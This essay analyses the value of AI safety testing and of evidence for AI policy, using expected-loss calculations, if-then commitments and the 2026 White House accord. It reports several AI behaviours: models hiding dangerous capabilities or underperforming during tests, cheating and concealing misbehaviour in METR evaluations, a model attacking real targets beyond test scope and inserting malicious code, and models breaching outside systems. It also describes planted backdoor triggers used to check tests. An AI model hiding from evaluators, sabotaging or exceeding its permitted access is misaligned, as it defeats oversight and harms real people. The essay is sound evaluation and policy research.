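| 90% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

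A clean result loses most of its value even if only a minority of dangerous models hide during testing, while a flag stays useful until almost all of them do. If releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000, a clean result can justify release only if safe models are at least six times as likely as dangerous ones to produce it. So if more than about 16 percent of dangerous models hide, no amount of this kind of testing can justify release.

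Hiding also changes which improvement is worth making. If half of dangerous models hide and the loss from a dangerous release is the original 100, the quick test's value falls from 1.43 to 0.23. Replacing it with the slow test would raise the value to 1.23, if the result could arrive in time. Preventing models from hiding would restore the quick test's value to 1.43 without the slow test's eight-week wait.

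To do that, testers may need deeper access as well as more time. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, partly so that they can use steering, which alters signals inside a model as it runs. If the model behaves worse when testers weaken the signals associated with being in a test, that is evidence that the model was hiding something.

Reading a model's written reasoning also helps, but may become less reliable. METR examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no sign that it had considered underperforming on purpose. Since then, models have become better at solving problems without writing out the steps. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

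Cheating by the model causes another error that extra runs do not remove. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It instead used OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

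METR adds that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether a developer's training is merely teaching its models to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to internal systems. According to GovAI, most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside groups could assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they were getting less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

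### Why a demonstrated danger is stronger evidence than a clean result

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people used.

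One confirmed run of this kind shows that the model will sometimes behave this way, but clean runs cannot show that it never would, because they cover only the situations testers thought of. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage by four models. In later tests of other models, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The institute warned that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and that evaluation awareness might have affected the results.

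Suppose a one-week search finds and confirms a danger in 10 percent of dangerous models and, because of mistakes in checking, in 0.5 percent of safe ones. A confirmed danger then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the company's probability that the model is dangerous from 3 percent to 38 percent. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 2.7 percent. The search is therefore good for discovering a reason to stop but very poor for establishing that the model is safe.

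A flag is this strong as evidence only after someone has checked it. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. The monitor also flagged seven runs for signs of deliberate underperformance, and all seven were false alarms. Checking a few dozen transcripts takes much less time than a new round of testing, so it is often possible even when time is short.

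The demonstration must also match the decision. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so the result is stronger evidence about the underlying model than about a public version that has them. It was also unclear whether the model believed its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

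Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes in a test that real people are simulated could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

A lack of visible problems can be a bad sign. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and this reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to detect worse problems. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

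### Three responses to a short window

METR had only three weeks to evaluate o3. It published its results, disclosed how short the evaluation had been, and warned that more thorough testing would probably reveal further capabilities. Readers could therefore treat the results as a minimum estimate of what o3 could do, and OpenAI released the model on schedule.

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account that Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment in preliminary testing but saw high levels of evaluation awareness. According to a passage in miclchen's collection, Apollo expected that designing experiments to get around this awareness would take a long time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

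Declining to give a verdict can be useful. Someone who took Apollo's preliminary look to be as reliable as the quick test in the running example would lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 3 to 0.77 percent on very little evidence. Apollo made that mistake less likely by withholding a verdict and letting Anthropic publish the reason.

In May 2025 Anthropic had neither established nor ruled out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models. It released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of precautions that includes tighter security for the weights and stronger filters against requests for help with such weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies made similar decisions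 that year.

| Response | Default it implies | Who has to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR reports on o3 with caveats | Release | Anyone who wants to stop the release |
| Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6 | Release, without a tester's reassurance | Anyone who wants to stop the release |
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Release with safeguards | Anyone who wants to release without them |

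Only Anthropic's response changed how a company released a model. METR and Apollo could decide what to publish, but not whether a model would be released by default. Apollo's refusal could have delayed Opus 4.6 only if Anthropic had committed beforehand to wait for an assessment.

### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

The company in the running example could also release the model with extra safeguards. Suppose these would prevent 80 percent of the harm from a dangerous model and add 0.5 to the expected loss whether or not the model is dangerous. The expected loss would then be 0.03 × 20 + 0.5, or 1.10, compared with 3.00 for releasing without the safeguards and 4.85 for holding the model back.

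Safeguards are the best of the three options when the chance of danger is between 0.6 and 18 percent. The chance is 0.77 percent after a clean result from the quick test and 11 percent after a flag. Both are within that range, so the quick test can no longer change the decision and has no value. The slow test would still be worth 0.80 if it finished in time, because the company would drop the safeguards after a clean result and hold the model back after a flag.

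The company also needs evidence that the safeguards work. If they prevented only 30 percent of the harm, releasing with them would have an expected loss of 2.60, and the company would do better to follow the quick test. Filters against weapons requests would do little to stop the model from sabotaging the company's own research.

Who should bear the burden of an inconclusive test depends partly on who caused the inconclusive result. The developer decides how long testers have, which version they see and whether they can examine the model's internals. A developer in a hurry has a reason to offer short and shallow access if inconclusive evidence leads to release, and better access if it leads to safeguards or a delay.

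The developer also bears only part of the harm from a mistake. Suppose a dangerous release causes a loss of 100, of which the developer bears 20 and other people bear the rest. The developer would then hold the model back only if the chance of danger was above 20 percent, instead of 4.8 percent, so it would release the model even if the quick test flagged it.

No finite test can prove a model safe, and if enough dangerous models can avoid detection, even a very long test may not come close to proving it. Requiring developers to prove safety could therefore amount to a ban. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Under annawang's proposed waiting period, delay is the default only until a fixed date, which avoids setting an impossible standard.

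A sensible compromise is to require the developer to show that release without extra precautions is justified, using a standard that is set in advance and that a test could meet. The written record of the decision should then include a row for an inconclusive result, next to those for a flag and a clean result. Without that row, the planned release will usually go ahead when the result is inconclusive. The row should also state what counts as inconclusive, such as too few runs, a late change to the model or signs that the model changed its behaviour because it recognised the test.

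### A reliable answer about older models

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help someone make weapons, partly because written tests are a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory performance directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks either with AI models or with only ordinary internet resources. Together, the tasks resemble part of the work of making a virus.

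Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, AI help made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with both no benefit and a substantial one.

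The results came out in February 2026, nine months after the decision about Claude Opus 4 and after developers had released GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The results could not show that these newer models were safe. Findings like these go out of date quickly, and developers had already made most of the release decisions they might have informed.

The trial can still inform other decisions. Models had scored well on written biology tests, but the effect in the laboratory was small. This is a reason to give less weight to a high written score when it is the only evidence of danger. The trial is also relevant to decisions about less advanced models with abilities close to those of the mid-2025 models, including models with public weights that nobody can withdraw.

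It should also help researchers design the next trial. If AI help doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have less than a one in three chance of detecting the effect. For an 80 percent chance, researchers would need about 320 people in each group. Measuring how far participants get through each task might be cheaper, because researchers can learn something even from people who never finish.

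The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 were easier to reverse than a release of its weights would have been, because Anthropic could relax them when better evidence arrived. Whether this trial was enough to justify the decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A range that includes a 2.6-fold increase is too wide for a company that considers help with a biological weapon catastrophic.

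## Evidence for claims made to policymakers

A company that misjudges its own model can change the safeguards the following week. Researchers who tell a legislature that AI models help novices make weapons have much less control over what happens next. Their audience includes many decision-makers, who would lose different amounts from a mistake. If the claim leads to a law, correcting that law may take years. Companies the law would regulate have a reason to look for errors in the claim and publicise them. If the claim proves false, policymakers may also pay less attention to the researchers' next warning, even if it is true.

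### Credibility as an error cost

Suppose researchers think a claim is 70 percent likely to be true. If policymakers act on it, the gain is 10 if it is true and the loss is 4 if it is false. The expected gain from making the claim, compared with staying silent, is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4, or 5.8. The expected gain is positive whenever the probability that the claim is true exceeds 4/14, or about 29 percent, so the researchers should make the claim.

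If a false claim also brings a loss of 20 in credibility, the total loss rises to 24 and the break-even probability to 24/34, or 71 percent. Making the claim now has an expected value of −0.2, so the researchers should stay silent, even though acting on their evidence would still do more good than harm on average.

Researchers can estimate the credibility loss from the warnings it would weaken. A loss of 20 would be about right if they expected to make ten more claims as valuable as this one, and a public mistake made policymakers about 34 percentage points less likely to heed each. If they expected to make only one more, the loss would be 2 and the break-even 38 percent.

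| Probability that the claim is true | Credibility loss below which it is worth making |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 60% | 11 |
| 70% | 19 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 90% | 86 |

Silence can also damage credibility, because people may trust the researchers less if they later learn that the researchers knew of a real danger and kept quiet. Suppose we count this loss of trust as 5. The break-even probability then falls from 71 to 62 percent, and the researchers should make the claim after all.

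Researchers may also bear only part of the damage from their mistakes. If they lose 5 and other people in their field lose the remaining 15, they will be tempted to make any claim that is more than 47 percent likely to be true. Claims that are between 47 and 71 percent likely to be true would then do more harm than good on average, because the false ones also harm the rest of the field.

### Stating the confidence

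The loss of 20 assumes that the researchers present the claim as established. If they say instead that it is about 70 percent likely, their audience should expect about three such claims in ten to be false. If a false claim then loses them only 5 in credibility, the break-even probability falls to 9/19, or 47 percent, and speaking is worth 4.3. Each policymaker can also compare the 70 percent with their own threshold, as in Jeffrey's proposal to report probabilities.

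A hedged claim may be less persuasive, so policymakers may not always act on it. If a false claim loses 5 in credibility whether or not they act, making the claim is still worthwhile as long as the chance that they act is above 26 percent.

Whether researchers can state their confidence also affects whether they should wait for better evidence. Suppose a further study is right 90 percent of the time. If it supports the claim, the probability rises to 95 percent, and the researchers can present the claim as established. Waiting is worth 5.58 if the decision is still open when the study is finished. If the researchers can only make flat assertions, speaking now has negative value, so they should wait even if the decision will probably close first. If they can state their confidence, speaking now is worth 4.3, and waiting is better only if the decision has more than a 77 percent chance of staying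 open. With a median deadline of 12 months and a constant chance of closing each month, waiting is better only if the study takes less than about four and a half months.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, handles disagreement. When IPCC authors cannot agree, they state their confidence in fixed terms tied to a scale of likelihoods. They may also describe competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments. A legislator can then see how likely a claim is and how much experts disagree about it.

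Researchers who give policymakers a probability for an AI risk should say what it is based on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of risk from AGI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. This objection is strong for forecasts of unprecedented events, but much weaker for a claim that a particular safeguard will fail a repeated test. Even if researchers refuse to give a probability, legislators voting on a bill still have to judge whether the danger is likely enough to act on.

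Opponents may also quote a claim without its probability. Researchers can make this harder by putting the probability in the same sentence as the claim, but this may not eliminate the credibility loss.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments risk making useless or harmful rules if they act early on AI, and being unprepared if they wait. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess.

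The dilemma is most severe where there is the least scientific evidence. According to the report, the evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, is now robust, but evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments.

Summaries of the evidence can also go out of date quickly. The report came out in February 2026 and covered work published before December 2025. According to the report, existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach did not meet that definition, but it was important evidence about what models would do without permission. A legislator who relied on the report would not have had that evidence.

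Formal consensus takes even longer. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to run pilot projects for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy, using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years. At that pace, developers would replace an AI model long before scientists reached a consensus on it, so the method suits questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which kinds of tests to trust.

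Waiting to decide has option value only if more evidence is coming. Some of the most useful evidence about AI may never appear unless someone is required to produce it. This is the main point of dispute over "evidence-based AI policy".

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can stop the evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put known dangers in writing, because the documents could help an opponent in court.

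The available evidence also leaves out some dangers because they are hard to measure. Subtle bias in a language model is harder to measure than openly offensive statements, and new harms are harder than familiar ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the calculation used earlier for METR's blackmail tests, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

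Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and fossil fuels. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign and later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The danger was real in all of these cases. A list of suspected dangers that turned out to be harmless would make demands for evidence look wiser. The history shows that an industry can abuse such demands, which is a reason to check who makes them, but it does not show whether a particular demand is reasonable.

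On the other side of the dispute, Bommasani and 16 co-authors published a case for science- and evidence-based AI policy in 2024. They argue that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They also want much more evidence, including research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. A rule for AI models alone may achieve little if search engines already provide the same dangerous information. They call for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring. In a later paper, Bommasani accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but argues that pursuing both aggressively is better than letting governments make policy without scientists.

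Casper and colleagues reply that the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that existing reports could meet them, and that the article gives regulators no particular role in obtaining the evidence. They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Such ties do not make an argument wrong, but disclosing them late reduces credibility. The same problem could affect a consensus reached at NeurIPS, where Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 sources of papers in 2023. Bommasani acknowledges the conference's ties to industry but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage them.

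The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing restrictions, and Bommasani and colleagues want more testing and reporting. They differ mainly on whether governments should already require companies to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on that question, because outside research cannot replace information that only developers hold.

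### Matching the standard to the measure

Casper and colleagues separate "process" regulation, which governs how developers work, from "substantive" regulation, which limits what they may do. In the food industry, requiring nutrition labels is process regulation and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. Limited understanding is a reason to require labels sooner, even though it can be a reason to delay a ban.

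The break-even calculation supports this distinction. Suppose a government can choose one of three measures against a suspected danger, with the following gains and losses.

| Measure | Gain if the danger is real | Loss if it is not | Break-even | Best choice when the danger's probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing duties | 3 | 0.5 | 14% | 14% to 58% |
| Licences | 7 | 6 | 46% | 58% to 82% |
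| Ban | 10 | 20 | 67% | Above 82% |

A ban has the highest break-even probability because it causes the largest loss if the danger is not real. That loss includes the products and firms that never appear during the years it may take to repeal the ban. A disclosure duty is usually easier to revise. A 30 percent chance of danger justifies a disclosure duty but nothing stronger.

Duties also produce information. Suppose they have a 40 percent chance of revealing whether the danger is real, and that the government could then switch to a ban or repeal the duties in time to gain half the benefit of having known from the start. This lowers the break-even for the duties from 14 to 8 percent.

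The rule that committal policy needs strong evidence is still too simple, because it considers only the error of acting against a danger that isn't real. If the danger were 20 times as harmful, the benefit of each measure when the danger was real would also be 20 times as large. The ban would then be the best choice once the probability of danger exceeded 19 percent, rather than 82 percent. A government facing a possible catastrophe may therefore have to adopt a strict measure on evidence that would be far too weak for an ordinary product ban.

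Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Some US proposals now follow this approach. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

One objection is that these measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" compared with the risks that AI poses to society. That comparison favors registration too much, because the downside should be compared with how much registration would reduce those risks. If no official has the time or skill to use the register, even a small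 amount of paperwork is wasted.

Another objection is that duties to produce evidence lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that heavier regulation was necessary. This is a good answer if the duties can also lead to lighter regulation. A law could make that more likely by setting a date on which the duties expire unless the legislature renews them.

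### Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action

A government can also decide how it will respond before the evidence arrives. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises to have particular safeguards ready if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, and to delay the model's development or release if the safeguards are not ready. Companies can adopt these if-then commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

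In the primer's example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may release it only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting that advice. The developer must also store the weights so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it should neither release nor store the model.

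People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still support the same commitment to add safeguards if a model reaches a tripwire. Suppose testing costs 0.2 and the safeguards cost 10. For a sceptic who thinks the model has a 5 percent chance of reaching the tripwire, the expected cost is 0.7. For someone who puts the chance at 80 percent, it is 8.2, but that person also expects to need the safeguards. They still have to agree that the test is fair and that the safeguards would be worth having if the model reached the tripwire.

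Agreeing in advance also saves time. In Hagiwara and colleagues' example, new rules for a chemical took effect two years after the test. A commitment already in law could remove much of that delay and leave more time for a slower, more reliable study.

The tripwire still needs a test. The ideal test would have novices try to make a weapon with and without the model's help, but that would be far too dangerous. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes are possible but slow and expensive. Most developers have therefore used quick tests that are easier than the dangerous task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Once models routinely pass, developers can no longer use the quick tests to show that a model is safe, and they need either a better test or the safeguards.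 Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 and chose the safeguards.

The primer recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest a model is close to the tripwire. A wider buffer reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The two sides should therefore agree on its width before they know which models it will affect.

A 2024 article in Transformer points out that the Bommasani group's proposed "blueprint", which would match possible conditions in society to policy responses, closely resembles an if-then commitment. Both sides of the dispute could therefore support this kind of rule, even if they chose different triggers.

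*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more serious objection. It lists commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and that companies should now pause as if they had promised to. Nobody made that promise, and a list of triggers written in hindsight can easily include only those that have since occurred. Still, the argument shows a weakness in vague commitments, which is that people can keep deciding a trigger has not quite been met unless it comes with a specified test, a threshold and someone with the power to act.

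### What could arrive before the White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that it is under 400 words long. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to create internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord adds that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

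The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force has 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle the technology, which gives it until 12 February.

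| Date | What is due | Days from 3 December | Evidence that could arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Internal safety team, external auditor, announced plan for controls | 28 | Records of past incidents, a two-week test |
| 31 January | Minimum internal standards, first board committee review (a goal) | 59 | An eight-week test begun by 6 December |
| 12 February | End of the task force's 120 days | 71 | An eight-week test begun by 18 December |
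| No date | Auditors' findings, possible laws | Unknown | Full audits, laboratory trials |

An auditor hired on 31 December would have about 20 working days before the standards were due, roughly the time the European code of practice describes as appropriate for a single evaluation. An eight-week test begun that day would finish on 25 February, after the standards were due and the task force's 120 days had ended. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees could therefore hold their first reviews without an external audit to evaluate.

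The controls are partly meant to stop models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways, and models have already done this in the Hugging Face breach and in UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5. The review of transcripts from the breach took six days, so a similar review of other incidents could finish before January. Auditors could also spend two weeks trying to get past the controls that each company already uses. A single confirmed failure would show that a control needs work.

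No study could show by 31 January that the new standards are adequate. Researchers who advise the companies or the task force should say with high confidence that models have crossed boundaries their testers set, and that any minimum standard should cover the known cases. They should say separately that nobody yet knows how often the new controls will fail. Keeping the two claims separate would protect the researchers' credibility if a control later failed, and would give the companies a reason to set a date for revising the standards once the auditors report.

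The government's own tests face a similar limit. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, under an order signed in June, the government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. At the pace of the running example, a month allows about 29 expert sessions, close to the average number Wald's test needs to clear a safe model. The full slow test needs more than a month, but it would have fitted within the 90 days.

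Outsiders may also be unable to judge the results. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the government's framework for reviewing advanced models, which it described as confidential. If officials declare a model safe under rules that nobody else can read, the public has to rely on the officials' reputation alone. Publishing the tests, thresholds and time allowed would let others judge how much confidence the result deserves, without revealing details that could help an attacker.

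## How the calculation misleads

The values in the running example look exact, but they depend on figures that somebody at the company supplied, such as the quick test's 80 percent accuracy, and on assumptions about what the company will do with the result. Some of these inputs will be guesses, and some will suit the people who provide them.

### Guessed error rates

Few people know the error rates of a new safety test, because there are hardly any models that are known to be dangerous on which to try it. In the running example, acting on a test's flags is worth

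$$3s-4.85f$$

where *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it flags. For the quick test, *s* is 80 percent and *f* is 20 percent, which gives 1.43. If the test really catches only 50 percent of dangerous models, its value falls to 0.53. At 32 percent it is worth nothing.

Overrating the test does limited damage here, because the company would have released the model without it anyway. Even if the test missed every dangerous model, following its flags would add only 0.97 to the expected loss, through needless delays. The damage is much greater when the company relies on a clean result to justify a release. If a dangerous release would cause a loss of 1,000, the slow test is worth 4.01, provided it misses 2 percent of dangerous models. If it actually misses half of them, trusting it raises the expected loss by 10.4 compared with holding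 the model back without any test.

The company may not notice the error for a long time, because a missed danger stays hidden until it does harm. One warning sign is an accuracy figure that comes only from the test's designers or from a handful of cases. A company that compares ten tests on guessed accuracy will also tend to pick the one with the most optimistic guess.

Evaluators can check a test on models with planted faults. Engineers copy a model they have good reason to think is safe, then train some of the copies to misbehave in a particular way, for example by sabotaging code whenever a certain phrase appears. Testers then examine all the copies without knowing which are faulty. They estimate *s* as the share of faulty copies they flag, and *f* as the share of untouched copies they flag.

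A small check leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the testers catch 8 of 10 planted faults, the 95 percent range for *s* is 44 to 97 percent, and the test's value could be from 0.36 to 1.95. If they catch 40 of 50, the range narrows to 66 to 90 percent and the value to between 1.02 and 1.73. Both calculations assume the false alarm rate is known, but the company should check it just as carefully. Nearly all the models are safe, so an extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the test's value more than an extra percentage point of misses.

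Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, particularly if a model with a natural fault recognises the test and hides the fault. A poor score therefore counts strongly against a test, more than a good score counts in its favour.

### Results that nobody acts on

When an executive ignores some of a test's flags at random, the test's value falls in proportion to the share ignored. Health economists have tried to measure this kind of loss, because doctors often adopt a recommended treatment slowly or only in part. In a lung cancer example in *Adjusting Estimates of the Expected Value of Information for Implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2016), a study was worth an estimated £25 million if doctors followed its results immediately and completely, but £8 million with more realistic uptake.

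*Expected Value of Sample Information with Imperfect Implementation* (Eckermann and Willan, 2016) objected that the £25 million figure assumed doctors would use the worst treatment without the study, instead of the one that looked best on current evidence. *Adjusting Expected Value of Sample Information Using Realistic Expectations around Implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2016) replied that the calculation had used the best one. That treatment was worth £293.12 million, about £25 million less than the £318.11 million expected after the study.

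The exchange shows how much a study's value depends on what would happen without it. Heath (2021) explains in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* that ignoring slow uptake can bias the estimate of that value in either direction. In Heath's example, a new treatment has a 57 percent chance of being more cost-effective than standard care, but clinicians don't use it because they worry about side effects. They begin to adopt it when that chance passes 60 percent, and uptake is complete only at 100 percent. On current evidence, the new treatment is already worth about $5,600 more per patient than standard care, so part of a further study's value is that it would persuade clinicians to use the treatment.

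When people respond to the strength of the evidence, some studies lose a larger share of their value than others. Suppose the executive holds a model back only when the chance of danger is above 20 percent. A flag from the quick test raises that chance to only 11 percent, so the executive would release the model anyway and the test is worth nothing. A flag from the slow test raises it to 38 percent, so the slow test keeps its full value if it arrives in time.

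The loss can also be larger than the share of ignored flags suggests. Suppose the executive is most reluctant to delay the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. If the executive therefore acts on 60 percent of false alarms but only 30 percent of correct flags, the quick test would lose about 90 percent of its value, even though the executive would act on 57 percent of all flags.

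A company that finds this pattern in its past decisions may gain more from changing how it uses results than from buying a better test. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of health economics, describes a common method that compares the value of further research with the value of better uptake. In the running example, if the executive ignores half of all flags at random, persuading the executive to act on all of them would add 0.72 to the quick test's value. Replacing the quick test with the slow one would add only 0.63, even if its result arrived in time.

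Evaluators can also design the study for the person who will use it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) simulates a manufacturer inspecting a batch of goods for a sceptical customer. The customer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and accepts the batch only if at least 80 percent sure it is good. The customer accepted fewer than 1 percent of batches when the manufacturer stopped inspecting as soon as its own doubts were settled. When the manufacturer planned its inspections to address the customer's doubts, it made 96 percent of the first five in the four suspect zones, and its average loss was 36 percent lower than with the best alternative plan.

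### When free evidence does harm

Good's theorem, that evidence never lowers expected utility, holds only if the evidence is free and the agent's choice does not change how likely each state is. The agent must also make consistent choices over time and have precise, well-behaved probabilities. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists these conditions and the researchers who showed how the theorem fails without them.

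The most familiar exception is evidence that takes time to gather, such as the five-year chemical test that left people exposed while it ran. Evidence can also do harm when other people react to it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose news of a flag always leaks and a rival then rushes out a less tested model, which adds an expected loss of 7 whatever the company does next. The quick test flags 21.8 percent of models, so the rival's reaction adds 1.53 to the expected loss on average, slightly more than the 1.43 that the test is worth. The company should therefore decide who will see the result before it runs the test.

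Similar problems arise when one person relies on another for information. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that, in some games where one player sends messages to another, the receiver can end up worse off by learning something beforehand. This happens because the sender changes what to say. If the sender didn't, the receiver could ignore the extra information and do no worse.

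Imprecise probabilities can also give free information a negative value. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns with ten marbles each. Together they hold ten black and ten white marbles, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between them. A coin toss selects an urn, and a gambler may bet that a marble drawn from it will be black, winning 3 or losing 1. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. If the gambler first learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. A gambler who judges each option by its worst possible expected value will then refuse the bet, and so would have paid almost 1 to avoid learning this.

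Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive decision rule, which allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. The gambler could also decide to bet before learning which urn it is, and then stick to that decision. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that information never has a negative value under the worst-case rule if the agent can commit to a plan in advance and one of the possible plans is to ignore the information. A company unsure of its probabilities therefore has another reason to write down, before the test begins, how it will respond to each result.

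People can also misread evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat AI advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw on some of the same evidence. In the model, they still benefit from the advice if the overlap is small. With more overlap, weak AI advice makes their decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice.

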